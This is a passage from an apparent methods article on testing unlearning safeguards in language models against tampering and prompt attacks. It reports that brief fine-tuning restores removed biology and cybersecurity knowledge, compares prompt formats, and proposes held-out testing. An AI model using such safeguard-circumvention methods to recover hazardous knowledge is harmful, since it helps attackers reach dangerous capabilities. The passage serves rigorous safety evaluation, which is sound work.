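A large change does not prove that the knowledge is gone, and the classes can be inconsistent with the answers. On Qwen3-32B, Adaptive-RMU lowered the biology score from 81.5% to 74.5% but is classed as a no-op. The score was 83.0% after NPO, which is classed as collateral dominant. The three sets of questions are more useful than the classes for interpreting a hazard score.

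The attack fine-tuned each unlearned model on five passes through 50 hazardous documents. The table shows three of the results as percentages, with an arrow from the score before the attack to the score after. Gradient ascent is an unlearning method that trains a model to predict hazardous text badly.

| Model and unlearning method | Hazardous questions | Undefended | General questions | Undefended |
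|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 29.4 → 56.8 | 57.0 | 64.7 → 64.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 25.7 → 25.7 | 57.0 | 26.8 → 28.7 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | 24.5 → 41.0 | 54.6 | 26.3 → 54.5 | 60.4 |

RMU is the simple case because the model's general accuracy was nearly normal before the attack and stayed there. The attack therefore specifically restored its answers to hazardous questions.

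After gradient ascent, the Zephyr model could hardly answer anything. The attack, which fine-tuned it on fifty documents about biology and cybersecurity, raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%. Those documents can't have taught it law, history and the many other subjects in MMLU, so the attack must have restored abilities the model had lost. The model regained 83% of its above-chance accuracy on general questions and 54% on hazardous ones. The hazard score therefore rose at least partly because the model could answer questions in general again.

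This makes no difference to an attacker, and 41.0% is still the score to report. But it changes what the result shows about the safeguard. A tester who saw only the hazardous questions might conclude that gradient ascent had hidden the dangerous knowledge and left everything else in place.

The Llama model with gradient ascent could mislead a tester in the other direction. It was broken both before and after the attack, so its unchanged hazard score could look like resistance to tampering. A stronger attack might repair it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* tested only one attack strength and warns that a stronger attack would recover more. It also acknowledges that unlearning may look different under other styles of prompt.

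The adjacent questions are less informative because the comparison of all three sets seems to use few of them. Its adjacent scores are all multiples of 2.5 points for biology and 5 points for cybersecurity, which suggests 40 and 20 questions respectively. At 60% accuracy, the standard errors would be about 8 points for biology and 11 for cybersecurity. A separate table for Llama-3.1-8B covers all 410 questions in the adjacent subjects, but only before the attack.

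### Why the highest of many scores is too high

Suppose an attacked model knows no hazardous biology and has an expected score of 25% under each of 20 settings. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, each score has a standard error of 1.21 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will average 25 + 1.87 × 1.21, or about 27.3%, even though no setting is better than any other.

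The table gives this excess in percentage points for different numbers of settings. The excess is larger for WMDP's chemistry questions because there are only 408 of them.

| Settings tried | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

If the undefended model scores 70%, an excess of 2.3 points adds about 5 percentage points to recovery. That would not change the conclusion about a safeguard that clearly failed, but it could make one that worked look as if it had failed slightly.

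Scores from settings that share the same questions are rarely independent. For example, a model that always answers B gets the same score under every prompt, so no score is higher than the others. If the scores have a correlation of *r*, the excess in the highest score due to chance is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.5, the excess for 20 settings falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. It also shrinks when one setting's true score is much higher than the rest, because that setting will nearly always come first.

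A simple check is to calculate how high the best score could go by luck. If the true accuracy is 25%, the highest score across 20 independent settings would reach 28.4% only about 5% of the time. With four settings, the same 5% threshold is 27.7%. Before any attack, the second TAR checkpoint scored 28.1% in the best of four formats, so it may have kept a little hazardous knowledge, but the evidence is weak.

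A better remedy is to split the questions in half. The tester runs every setting on one half, picks the setting with the highest score, and reports that setting's score on the other half. The second half wasn't used to choose the setting, so luck in the first half can't inflate the reported score.

Splitting the questions makes the score less precise. A score on 637 questions has a standard error of 1.7 points near chance, compared with 1.2 on the full set. The tester may also pick the wrong setting. Suppose two settings have true accuracies of 30% and 27%, and their errors are independent. If the tester chooses between them using half of the questions, the 27% setting would score higher about 12% of the time. The reported score would then average 29.6% instead of 30%, which slightly understates the worst-case hazard.

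Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers most of the lost precision, because every question then counts once in the reported score. If the two halves lead to different settings, the average describes the procedure for choosing a setting rather than any single prompt, and testers should name both settings.

Choosing among attacked models is a slightly different problem. If an attacker fine-tunes a model 40 times, some of the resulting models really will be more dangerous than others, and the attacker can keep the most dangerous one. A worst-case estimate should include that variation but not a model's luck on a particular set of questions. Testing the chosen model on fresh questions removes the effect of luck while preserving the real differences between models.

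### Whether fine-tuning makes prompt search unnecessary

If fine-tuning nearly always brings out more capability than any prompt can, a tester could spend the whole budget on tampering attacks and use one standard prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence for this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight methods, against five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. Four of the prompt attacks searched automatically for a prompt or for text to add to it.

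Two of the six tampering attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, one with LoRA and one by changing all the weights. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also compared these fine-tuning attacks with a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models.

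The attacks were short, using at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The table shows WMDP biology scores in percent for selected methods, using the version of each that best combined unlearning with general ability. The last column gives pre-attack scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of written conversation.

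| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

For ELM, RMU and GradDiff, a tester limited to one kind of attack should clearly use fine-tuning. GradDiff's low MT-Bench score suggests that its rise in hazard score, like that of the broken Zephyr model, may partly reflect repair of the model's general ability.

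The results for the undefended model suggest a gap in this argument. It had no safeguard to remove, and tampering raised its score by only one point, but the best prompt attack raised it by five. Prompts can evidently raise a model's score even when no safeguard is suppressing its knowledge. Che and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack but did not report a prompt search on models they had already fine-tuned. An attacker with the weights can do both, so the score after fine-tuning may still be several points below the worst case.

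TAR is a different kind of exception, because only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its biology score by more than 10 points. Qi and colleagues pushed the second TAR checkpoint above 60% with longer fine-tuning, so the short attacks probably underestimated the danger. When fine-tuning appears to fail, a tester can't assume that it has already revealed everything a different prompt could. Researchers also reported in 2026 that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can fail against attacks that don't use it.

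Some forms of tampering may be more useful for warning of harmful prompt attacks than for setting the worst case. Disturbing a model's activations, pruning its weights and fine-tuning it on harmless text all gave results that correlated with those of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. These results all come from one base model, so the relationship could differ for others.

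Strong fine-tuning therefore makes a long prompt search less necessary, but evaluators still need to test several formats. Che and colleagues developed their prompt attacks on 64 separate WMDP questions, a sensible precaution against the selection problem. However, they still took the best of five attacks on the test questions, so the rises of one or two points for TAR and GradDiff could be due to chance.

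### A test procedure

For a multiple-choice hazard test, a fairly small set of settings would cover most of the effects that have changed published results:

1. Before testing, write down the class of attackers, the attacks and every test setting. Use three prompt formats: the standard prompt without a chat template, the model's ordinary chat template without safety instructions, and the format of the attack's training data. Include the BOS token wherever the model's normal use would.
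2. Run each format with no solved examples and with five from an unrelated subject. This makes six prompts for each question.
3. Score each prompt by letter probability and by a written answer that a judge model or a person reads in full. For a reasoning model, take the letter probabilities after the reasoning trace, and add a second reasoning setting.
4. Run the same six prompts and both scoring rules on the undefended model and on the safeguarded model before the attack.
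5. Choose the highest-scoring setting on half of the questions and report its score on the other half.
6. Test general questions before and after the attack, to show whether the attack repaired a broken model.
7. Publish every score, along with the share of written replies that had no readable answer.

The set of settings includes the format used in the attack because the attacker can reuse it. When a question is sampled repeatedly, a single correct answer should count as a success only if the attacker could recognize it as correct. For tests of refusal, two judges can replace the two scoring rules.

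The next table shows what a published result might look like. The numbers are invented percentages on the WMDP biology questions.

| Prompt | Undefended, letter | Undefended, written | Attacked, letter | Attacked, written | Attacked, no readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 62 | 41 | 30 | 35 |
| Standard, five examples | 71 | 70 | 46 | 45 | 4 |
| Chat template | 55 | 68 | 38 | 49 | 6 |
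| Chat template, five examples | 66 | 69 | 44 | 50 | 3 |
| Attack's format | 64 | 67 | 47 | 53 | 3 |
| Attack's format, five examples | 67 | 69 | 48 | 51 | 2 |

The attacked model's scores range from 30% to 53%. Suppose the tester used half of the questions to choose a setting, which was written answers in the attack's format, and the model scored 51% on the other half. The headline result would be 51%, with a standard error of 2 points. The undefended model scored 67% in the same setting, so recovery is (51 − 25) ÷ (67 − 25), or 62%. A tester who used only the standard prompt and letter probabilities would have reported 41% and a recovery of 36%.

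The full range helps readers see why the highest score is high. Here, the 30% score comes with a 35% rate of unreadable replies, so it is weak evidence of what the model knows. If the scores had ranged from 49% to 53%, the choice of prompt would hardly matter. If one prompt had scored 53% and the others near 25%, that prompt would deserve a closer look, because either the safeguard fails on a narrow set of prompts or something in that prompt reveals the answers.

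Six prompts for each of 1,273 questions make 7,638 prompts per model. For 28 attacked versions, like those in the original TAR tests, the total is 213,864. A tester could avoid running most of these by screening the attacked models in one format and running the full set on only some of them. These should include the highest scorers and a few that stayed near chance even though the attack seemed to train normally, because a change of prompt is most likely to matter for those.

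### The case for one fixed format

Many researchers use a single format for good reasons. It lets readers compare a new safeguard with older ones without rerunning every model. It uses less of the testing budget, which leaves more for attacks. It also limits testers' freedom to choose prompts. Otherwise, a critic who keeps trying new prompts may eventually find one that makes a safeguard look bad by chance, and a developer may leave out the damaging ones.

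The procedure above includes the standard format as one of its six prompts, so older results remain comparable. Declaring the settings in advance and holding back half of the questions limit both kinds of cherry-picking. A tester who thinks of a useful prompt later can still try it, but should label it as an addition and check it on questions that did not influence it.

A fixed format can also test some models less fairly than others, even though the prompts are the same. Hossain and colleagues' extraction rule was accurate for almost all of their models, but not for TAR. That is a serious weakness in a test of safeguards, because safeguard training can break a model's answer format. Safeguard training can also suppress knowledge mainly in the format that developers use for testing, as happened with the first TAR checkpoint before any attack.

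One format is enough to show that a safeguard has failed, since a high score in any fair format proves that the attacker can get at the knowledge. One format is also reasonable for screening hundreds of attacks or tracking one model during training. Claiming that a safeguard has held requires testing more formats, because the claim is that none of the attacker's options work, and changing the prompt is the easiest of those options.
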